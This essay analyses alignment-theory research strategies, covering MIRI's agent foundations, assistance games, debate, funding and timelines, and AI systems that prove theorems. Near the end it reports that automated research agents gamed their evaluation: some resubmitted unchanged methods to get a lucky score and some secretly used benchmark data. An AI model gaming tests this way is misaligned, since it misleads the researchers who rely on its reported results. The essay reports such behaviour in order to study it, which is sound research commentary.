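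One enthusiastic reviewer is weaker evidence that a formalism is important if the funder has asked many people. With the invented figures above, the chance that at least one of eight independent reviewers is enthusiastic is 94% for an important formalism and 57% for an unimportant one. Learning only that at least one of them was enthusiastic should raise the funder's estimate that the formalism is important from 50% to 62%, compared with 75% if the funder had asked a single reviewer. Outsiders also couldn't examine the reviewer's reasoning. When a critic asked for it, Open Philanthropy replied that it didn't have permission to share the review or the reviewer's name.

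Open Philanthropy continued to fund MIRI, with about $2.7 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) lists its Committee for Effective Altruism Support as the investigator for the 2019 grant. The later grants are therefore weaker evidence of specialists' opinions than the 2017 grant, which Open Philanthropy explicitly linked to a technical review.

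### Dewey's argument from missing advocates

Earlier in 2017, Dewey had argued that HRAD's lack of strong supporters among AI researchers counted against it. He would have expected a reasonable number of them to recognise good basic science even if its style wasn't to their taste, and to find HRAD more interesting if it applied to systems like today's. The reviews contributed to his low estimate of HRAD's chance of helping.

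He thought MIRI's position outside academia and its unfamiliar way of writing about its work explained only part of researchers' lack of interest in HRAD. The reviewers had generally described the papers' aims thoughtfully, and some had admired Fallenstein and Kumar's work. AI researchers had also taken up other topics that MIRI promoted, such as corrigibility and how to specify human values, and Stuart Russell had made value alignment a central theme of his work.

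This comparison doesn't show whether researchers preferred to study human values and shutdown over logical uncertainty because those were better problems or because they already knew how to work on them. Russell's group could study human values and shutdown with inverse reinforcement learning and game theory. Researchers who wanted to study logical uncertainty had no equally convenient starting point.

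Dewey offered MIRI's work on decision theory as a counterexample. He was fairly sure it was a significant advance in philosophy, yet it had won few advocates among professional philosophers. His confidence came mostly from conversations with a very small number of philosophers who had evaluated the work seriously, and partly from the absence of good objections. He therefore blamed social dynamics and poor communication for the other philosophers' lack of interest. He had no similar endorsements for HRAD, so he didn't excuse it in the same way.

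This is a reasonable way to treat the two cases, but it implies that a few people who have studied a subject closely are better judges than many who haven't. By that standard, the enthusiastic review of logical induction deserved considerable weight when it arrived, and so did the doubts of Open Philanthropy's advisors, several of whom had also examined the work in detail.

### Is framing a problem an achievement?

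Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who donated to MIRI in 2016, called the comparison with a graduate student "bemusingly unfair". He thought MIRI had done important work by stating problems in technical terms. Once a problem has been stated this way, the solution may not be hard, so a reviewer who looks for difficult proofs will miss the main contribution. He also thought quick progress was much easier when filling in the details of an established field than when laying the groundwork for a new one. He could believe that MIRI's output matched that of some of the most talented mathematics doctoral students at Oxford, but thought Open Philanthropy's wording suggested a much lower standard.

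Steinhardt replied that he and other reviewers cared a lot about building theories. One reviewer of *Inductive Coherence*, for example, had questioned whether its definition suited the problem, asking why anyone should want the condition it imposed on sequences of statements in which each implies the next. Steinhardt added that nobody can judge a definition without seeing what theory it supports. Cotton-Barratt admitted that he had underestimated how far the reviews had addressed this. He still gave MIRI the benefit of the doubt when it failed to explain the value of its work, but he thought Open Philanthropy's reviewers had taken the failure as a sign that there might not be much value to explain.

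Cotton-Barratt then discussed clarity with Anna Salamon, who had argued that AI safety still lacked a paradigm. He said that trying to write clearly improves research as well as its presentation, because researchers may discover that they don't understand something they thought they did. Salamon agreed but still had doubts about choosing projects because they would be easy to explain, and Cotton-Barratt accepted the distinction.

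A funder will find it hard to reward clear writing without also encouraging researchers to choose projects that are easy to explain. Salamon pointed out that the easiest thing for her to observe is whether the research makes sense to her. Cotton-Barratt suspected that MIRI put too little effort into explaining its foundations. He suggested that its researchers separate their reasons for choosing a definition from the mathematics that follows, and give their real reasons even if these are only a "slightly incoherent intuition". A specialist could then check the theorems while someone else considered whether the definition was worth studying.

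### Familiar mathematics and suitable mathematics

Soares included an earlier comment in which Eliezer Yudkowsky challenged the use of technical difficulty as a measure of progress. Yudkowsky expected the techniques that make AI safe to have very simple cores, which most reviewers would think they could have invented themselves. He saw complicated proofs as a sign that MIRI was still struggling with a confusing subject. If he was right, reviewers who reward difficulty will tend to favour the wrong papers. But a trivial idea can look as simple as a deep one, so outsiders cannot use his view to tell them apart.

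The 2016 review is evidence that specialists can find faulty proofs, missing references and impractical algorithms in unfamiliar work. MIRI accepted many of these criticisms. But the review can't settle whether experts treat new formalisms unfairly, because it covered a small, unusual selection of one institute's work and the same reviewers didn't assess adapted formalisms for comparison. The five results reviewed didn't include the work on reflective oracles, which Soares had also suggested and given at least a 40% chance of a good outside verdict.

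Acceptance by specialists is much weaker evidence that a formalism suits alignment than that its mathematics is sound. The reviewers admired Fallenstein and Kumar's paper as skilled work in an established area of logic, but the advisors doubted its relevance for unrelated reasons. Adapted formalisms have the same problem, since a game theorist can check the theorem in *The Off-Switch Game* without knowing whether its assumptions fit a real robot.

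## What the results since 2016 show

Researchers have had ten years to develop the ideas in the two 2016 papers. Anyone comparing the results should choose the measures before seeing how each strategy did, because a defender of either one could otherwise pick the measure that favors it.

### Four tests

A formalism invented or extended for alignment could show its worth in at least four ways:

1. People other than its inventors build on it, by proving more theorems with it or applying it to new problems.
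2. Someone has tried it on a trained network.
3. A company that trains advanced AI uses it to build or check its products. An experiment by the company's researchers doesn't count.
4. It has changed how people state the problem, including people who don't use the formalism.

In the table below, "none reported" means that nobody has publicly announced such a result, although someone may have one in private.

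| Strategy | Formalism | Others build on it | Tried on trained networks | Used by a developer | Changed the problem's statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted | Assistance games | Yes, several groups | Yes, in Minecraft | None reported | Yes: deference depends on what the machine doesn't know |
| Adapted | Causal influence diagrams | Yes, mostly people close to the original group | Yes, through MONA | Experiments only | Yes: incentives are paths in a graph |
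| Borrowed | Debate | Yes, including outside complexity theorists | Yes, on language models | Experiments only | Yes: oversight depends on what a weak judge can check |
| Borrowed | Singular learning theory | Yes | Yes, including large models | None reported | Partly |
| Borrowed | Computational mechanics | A little | Yes, on artificial data | None reported | Not yet |
| Borrowed, with new parts | Heuristic arguments | A little | Yes, on small models | None reported | Partly |
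| Invented | Logical induction | Yes, in decision theory | None reported | None reported | Yes: doubt about a calculation has an exact standard |
| Invented | Infra-Bayesianism | Yes, a few people | None reported | None reported | Partly |
| Invented | Factored spaces and natural latents | A little | None reported | None reported | Partly |

The clearest difference is on the second test. Researchers have tried all the adapted and borrowed formalisms on trained networks, but the closest anyone has come with infra-Bayesianism is a small program that chose between two options. The choice of mathematics partly explains this difference. Theorists can apply a model made of policies and rewards to a network straight away, but if they have defined an ideal reasoner with an impractical algorithm, they must first find a practical one.

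A formalism can pass the second test and still do badly. Methods based on heuristic arguments did worse than importance sampling on small language models. But ARC learned something about its programme from that result, whereas there has been no comparable chance to find out whether logical induction is wrong.

No formalism in the table passes the third test. MONA comes closest, since researchers used it to train a version of Gemini, but they recommended it for more capable systems than those of early 2025.

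The fourth test is the hardest to apply, because people disagree about who changed the question. MIRI listed corrigibility among its open problems in 2014. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then formulated part of that problem as a game, and Carey used an assistance game to examine utility indifference, another idea on MIRI's list. The table lists this progress under assistance games, although MIRI's researchers helped pose the question. Because the table scores only formalisms, it understates how much researchers who wanted new mathematics contributed to work that used existing mathematics.

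### What developers owe to either strategy

RLHF, developers' main method for making chatbots helpful, has a similar history. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) set out a research direction in which a system learns a reward function from its user's feedback and then learns to maximize it. The paper takes problem definitions from many earlier writers, including Soares, Fallenstein and Jessica Taylor of MIRI, but states its approach in the standard framework of reinforcement learning.

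RLHF also resembles inverse reinforcement learning, because in both cases a machine infers a reward from people. In RLHF, the evidence is people's ratings of a chatbot's answers rather than observations of people pursuing their own goals. Unlike an assistance game, RLHF does not normally treat the person as a second player who teaches on purpose, and the chatbot has no explicit probability distribution over what the person wants.

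Developers have therefore benefited most from the ordinary formalism that adapters start from, and little from the extensions that alignment theorists have added. This only weakly supports adaptation as a strategy for theorists, because engineers would have used reinforcement learning anyway. MIRI helped developers by naming problems, but how much it helped is uncertain, since a citation doesn't show that later researchers would have missed the problem without MIRI.

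### MIRI's search for new foundations

In 2018 MIRI announced a more radical attempt at invention than anything in the table. Alongside their work on agent foundations, its researchers were "seeking entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" to replace gradient descent. They wanted a method that would apply as widely as it does but produce systems people could understand and align. They weren't trying to match the speed of existing methods, and Soares warned that their algorithms wouldn't be sorting pictures of cats any time soon.

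The researchers tested their ideas by building software, much of it in the programming language Haskell, so MIRI could use good engineers as well as the unusual kind of mathematician that agent foundations required. Benja Fallenstein had begun a precursor to this work about three years earlier. By 2018 nobody involved expected the work to end soon, and some hoped it would lead to a way to address all the basic problems of alignment. MIRI decided not to share the technical details.

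Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) included Soares's verdict that the project had "largely failed". He meant that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in the project to make it their main work. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. Progress had also been too slow, and Soares argued that because alignment researchers face a deadline, they should abandon a project that is too slow even if it might eventually succeed. Some of the staff left, some tried to rescue the research and others started new experiments.

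This verdict applies to the attempt to replace the machinery of AI, not to logical induction or MIRI's other attempts to define concepts. In the same post, MIRI chose two invented frameworks, infra-Bayesianism and Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, as its most interesting public work of 2020. Standard models take the boundary between an agent and its environment as given, while in Cartesian frames it depends on how someone divides up a physical situation.

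MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans while supporting both lines of research on a smaller scale. In January 2024, its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced a change of mission in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. MIRI would seek an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Its leaders had lost hope that anyone would solve the technical problems in time. They had also found politicians and the public more willing to listen than they expected. One staff member dissented in the announcement, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength and that its experience with agent foundations could help produce theoretical frameworks for safety standards.

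MIRI (2024) announced in June that the Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky had sponsored the team but no longer expected such research to produce significant results soon enough. Before the split, MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a new focus or hosting it as an independent group with its own restricted funding.

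Abram Demski was among those who lost their jobs. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), he wrote that he expected to continue with agent foundations and invited readers to pay him through a monthly subscription. He was still mainly studying when one intelligence can trust another, such as its own modified successor, a question from MIRI's 2014 agenda. According to comments on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), supporters set up an organisation called AFFINE to raise money for several of the former staff, but it received relatively little, and the researchers seemed likely to apply for grants separately. Other MIRI researchers had already moved to work closer to machine learning. Evan Hubinger went to Anthropic, and Buck Shlegeris went to Redwood Research, an AI safety research nonprofit.

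Opinions within MIRI about the value of this work are mixed. Duncan Sabien, an employee speaking for himself in the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, called the Agent Foundations team a "slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. He also said that an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 involved many people and resulted in "(essentially) nothing", though he still thought it had been the right bet. Because he works at MIRI, his praise is weaker evidence than his admission of failure. Both judgements fit the table, which shows that invented formalisms have influenced how people think but have not been used in the systems people build.

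### What weakens the comparison

Different numbers of people worked on each strategy. If each year of one researcher's work has a 1% chance of producing a result that someone can try on a trained network, the chance of no result is about 13% after 200 such years and about 82% after 20. A small group's failure is therefore very weak evidence about the quality of its mathematics. Adapters also benefit from the work of people who have never thought about alignment. AssistanceZero, for example, builds on DeepMind's AlphaZero.

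Funding allows only a rough comparison of the two approaches. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year on all its work from 2019 to 2023, or between $29 million and $36 million in total (MIRI 2024). Coefficient Giving has awarded more than four times as much to Resolution, which mostly borrows its mathematics, though part of that is conditional. Money for new mathematics was therefore limited, but MIRI was not short of money by the standards of theoretical research.

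Theory also takes a long time to become useful, whichever strategy produced it. Researchers described assistance games in 2016 but didn't solve one on the scale of AssistanceZero until 2025. Watanabe began his theory of singular models in the late 1990s, and Lau and colleagues proposed a way to apply it to large networks in 2023. After its first ten years, Watanabe's theory would have failed the second test. Logical induction is only ten years old, so its blank entries in the table aren't unusual. However, the same excuse could be made for a theory of any age, including Solomonoff's, which is more than sixty years old.

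The table also includes only formalisms that produced something to report. If a student tries to state a problem as a Markov decision process, gets nowhere and changes topic, nobody publishes the result, so adaptation might fail far more often than it seems to. MIRI did publish its verdict on the search for new foundations, so critics of invention can cite a prominent failure, while failures of adaptation are scattered among many people and mostly unknown. Comparing success rates would require a count of all attempts at each strategy, and no such count appears to exist.

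Private results make this worse. MIRI kept most of its research private from 2018 onwards because it feared helping others to build dangerous AI. Soares said in 2018 that he had solved the original version of one problem from the 2014 agenda, and that a paper would follow "eventually". Outsiders can't score work like this, or learn from it if it failed. Demski came to think that secrecy had also slowed the research, because private researchers miss out on public feedback. He recalled that people at MIRI assumed something would happen if anyone had a good enough idea, but it was never clear to him what. Developers also keep secrets, so one of them may already use a formalism marked "none reported" in the table.

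Finally, researchers chose their mathematics before they knew how much of AI deep learning would take over. Neither the assistance game of 2016 nor the logical induction criterion describes how a network learns. Researchers who adapted existing formalisms had an advantage because the people who trained networks also talked about policies and rewards. That was only partly luck, since a formalism that describes any decision-maker is more likely to survive a change in technology than one tied to a particular design. But logical induction is also general in this way, because its criterion applies to any reasoner that assigns probabilities.

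MIRI took machine learning into account. Taylor and colleagues (2016) wrote a second agenda for the institute with eight research areas for advanced machine learning systems. These covered both how to specify goals and how to avoid harm when the specified goals are wrong. MIRI's search for new foundations was also a deliberate response to gradient descent, which its researchers thought would produce systems too opaque to align.

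Critics see a deeper mistake. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, one of them quoted a review by Clara Collier, who wrote that Yudkowsky had doubted neural networks for years and later admitted this was an error, yet kept the same conclusions about AI. Sabien replied that Yudkowsky had only guessed which kind of AI would succeed, and that his argument didn't depend on the guess. If Sabien is right, the success of deep learning is not evidence against MIRI's view of the danger. It still matters for the choice of formalism, because an institute that hoped to replace gradient descent had much more to replace by 2020 than in 2016.

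### How much time is left

Even a successful formalism is of no use if it comes too late. In late 2023, MIRI asked most of its researchers when they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. The median answer was 9 years and the mean was 14.6, with one person answering 52.

Suppose a new theory of agents would take 15 years and then have a 20% chance of making advanced AI safe, while a project based on known methods would take three years and have a 5% chance. If researchers think there is a 25% chance of having 15 years and an 80% chance of having three, the new theory's overall chance of success is $0.25 \times 0.2 = 5\%$ and the quicker project's is $0.8 \times 0.05 = 4\%$. If the chance of having 15 years falls to 5%, the new theory's overall chance falls to 1%. Two people who agree about the mathematics can therefore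 recommend opposite strategies because they disagree about how much time is left.

David Manheim, who helped catalogue the arguments for HRAD, wrote in 2023 that it was too early to abandon mathematical work for lack of time. He pointed out that many machine learning safety researchers were studying problems that theorists had identified years earlier, so theory can help without being finished. He also noted that short deadlines hurt every approach, and that a complete technical solution is needed within a few years only if governments fail to secure more time.

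In his most interesting argument, Manheim distinguishes AGI from superintelligence. He thought people might keep the first AGI systems under control for a decade or two with imperfect methods, such as human supervision and limits on where companies deploy them. He expected these methods to fail for much more capable systems, but thought theorists could use the time in between. This would make slow research worthwhile even if AGI arrives soon. But the argument depends on a long gap between AGI and superintelligence. The gap could be short if AI systems speed up AI research, and theorists would not have even a decade if Irving's forecast is right.

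Manheim also argued that mathematical work takes little from more urgent projects, because safety research on language models was no longer very short of money and many of the people who could do the mathematics were less suited to training networks. The argument is less convincing now that UK AISI has offered theorists problems in their own fields. A complexity theorist who works on infra-Bayesianism could instead be improving the guarantees for debate.

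He considered this type of research among the least likely to make AI more powerful. A commenter was less sure, because anyone who studies the limits of planning may discover how to plan better. For this reason, the commenter had avoided publishing several ideas for more than a year.

If governments halt AI development, as MIRI advocates, slow foundational research seems well suited to the extra time. A reader of *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* therefore asked why MIRI wouldn't at least host the team. Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered that its leaders still supported some alignment research and were open to projects that would pay off only after a halt, but didn't have enough hope in agent foundations. He personally thought it was good that the research existed. His answer suggests that lack of time, the reason the leaders had given for ending their support, was not their only one.

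### The argument from a portfolio

Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, recommended funding several strategies because nobody knows what future AI systems will look like. She arranged research groups by how closely they expect future systems to resemble present ones. Researchers who expect a close resemblance have reason to run experiments now, while those who expect less resemblance have more reason to work from first principles. She found that safety researchers in industry tended to assume more similarity than those at MIRI.

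She thought a line of research was worth pursuing if it helped cover the range of reasonable assumptions. MIRI's work was controversial, but she considered it quite useful because it combined assumptions that no other group was exploring. She also found gaps in this range. For example, MIRI studied a single unified agent, and few people were asking how to make a system safe if it consists of many separately trained parts.

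Some invented numbers show when this argument works. Suppose there is a 70% chance that future AI will resemble present AI, and nine groups assume that it will. Each has a 10% chance of solving the problem if its assumption is correct. A tenth group with the same assumption makes a difference only if the other nine fail, so it adds

$$0.7 \times 0.9^9 \times 0.1 \approx 2.7\%$$

to the overall chance of success. A tenth group that makes the opposite assumption adds $0.3 \times 0.1 = 3\%$, although its assumption is less than half as likely. If there were only four groups to begin with, another one like them would add 4.6% and would be the better choice.

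The argument is therefore strongest when most researchers share an assumption, which is more clearly the case now than in 2017. But the alternative must also remain plausible. If the chance that future AI will be very different falls from 30% to 10%, the unusual group adds only 1%. The success of deep learning has made MIRI's assumptions rarer among researchers, which strengthens the argument, but also less likely to be correct, which weakens it.

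Krakovna's argument also doesn't establish which new formalism a funder should support. There are endless unusual assumptions one could make, and she applied her argument only to reasonable ones, so a funder still has to decide which are reasonable. The 2016 review of MIRI's work shows how hard that can be. Her reasoning supports funding some work on new mathematics, but not funding a particular theory after its own authors have lost hope in it.

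### When machines write the proofs

AI systems that prove theorems could reduce the time either strategy needs. In May 2026 OpenAI published an unreleased model's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed with ten more results, each solving or making substantial progress on a long-standing open problem. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) lists coding theory, quantum complexity and lattice cryptography among the fields where OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has produced results, and notes that Anthropic and Google have also reported advances.

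In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model as part of *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs that Lean can check. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors, so it is too early to count all the results as theorems.

Researchers who borrow mathematics are most obviously placed to benefit from these models, because they already have precisely stated open questions in fields where the models do well. Someone could ask a model to improve the bounds for prover-estimator debate, or to settle ARC's no-coincidence conjecture, without first explaining alignment.

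Inventors could benefit even more in one respect, because they have to prove the basic properties of a new formalism themselves. If a model can do this in a day, starting from new definitions takes much less work. An inventor could also ask the model for the strangest consequences of a definition, such as that rocks count as goal-directed, before she becomes attached to it.

Other AI systems already carry out alignment experiments. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave this work to agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers chose ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and reward hacking, and three to five benchmarks for each. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on small language models,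 with about 30 minutes of training per method. The agents could see one another's results but not the test questions.

A method's score on each benchmark was the share it closed of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result. Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, so a method couldn't succeed by ignoring a benchmark. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero.

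In all ten cases, the leading method also outperformed the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the ten problems. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison was uneven because the researchers had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' method was the best of roughly 150. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 recorded runs and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and others secretly used benchmark data.

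People, not the agents, defined deception when they chose the benchmarks. The working definition was "stating something it privately knows to be false when pressured". When the agents optimized against a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests, so the quality of the result depended on how well people had chosen what to measure. Chen and colleagues propose a similar division of labour for future work, in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine them.

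*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI, 2026) explains why choosing what to measure is harder to hand over to AI agents. It calls a task "crisp" if people can verify success, as they can with a mathematical proof, and "fuzzy" if it lacks clear criteria. On some fuzzy tasks, human judgement is systematically wrong. The paper's examples of such tasks include deciding how well a measurable proxy, such as an honesty test, indicates alignment itself, and deciding which research directions deserve support. Agents trained on people's flawed judgements of these tasks will learn to make the mistakes that people are least likely to notice.

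The mathematician Terence Tao expects a comparable division of labor in mathematics. In a passage from *IEEE Spectrum* that Willison (2026) quotes, he imagines large collaborations in which people do the creative parts and AI systems do most of the technical work.

One can infer from these accounts that if proofs become easy to produce, good definitions would be the scarce input in alignment theory, though neither Tao nor the researchers at UK AISI and Anthropic make that claim. Suppose a theorist spends three months finding a definition and nine months proving theorems about it. If a machine makes the proofs ten times faster, the project takes 3.9 months instead of twelve, and finding the definition takes up 77% of that time instead of 25%.

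If this is right, theorists in both camps should spend more of their time choosing definitions, which inventors have always considered the most important part. They don't necessarily need new mathematics for this, since Shannon managed without it. When proofs take little effort, it is also easier to build a large, impressive theory on a definition that doesn't fit any real agent, and Lean can confirm every theorem in such a theory without revealing the problem.

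Definitions may not stay scarce. Bowkis and colleagues describe a later stage of automation in which agents propose new research paradigms and measures, and people act more like a funding body. Chen and colleagues found that starting their agents from a human idea didn't improve the results, though those ideas were about how to train a model, not what to measure. If agents also become good at proposing definitions, people will still have to judge whether the definitions capture what they care about, and there will be many more to judge.

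The prospect of such help gives some researchers a reason to continue work on agent foundations. One supporter of the former MIRI team wrote in 2024 that the research should be ready for when AI systems can assist with it. A person who has spent years studying what it means to trust a successor will know which theorems to ask for and which definitions have already failed. Manheim accepts that general AI systems could help with the mathematics of safety, but expects them to help at least as much with making AI more powerful, and he would prefer a pause.
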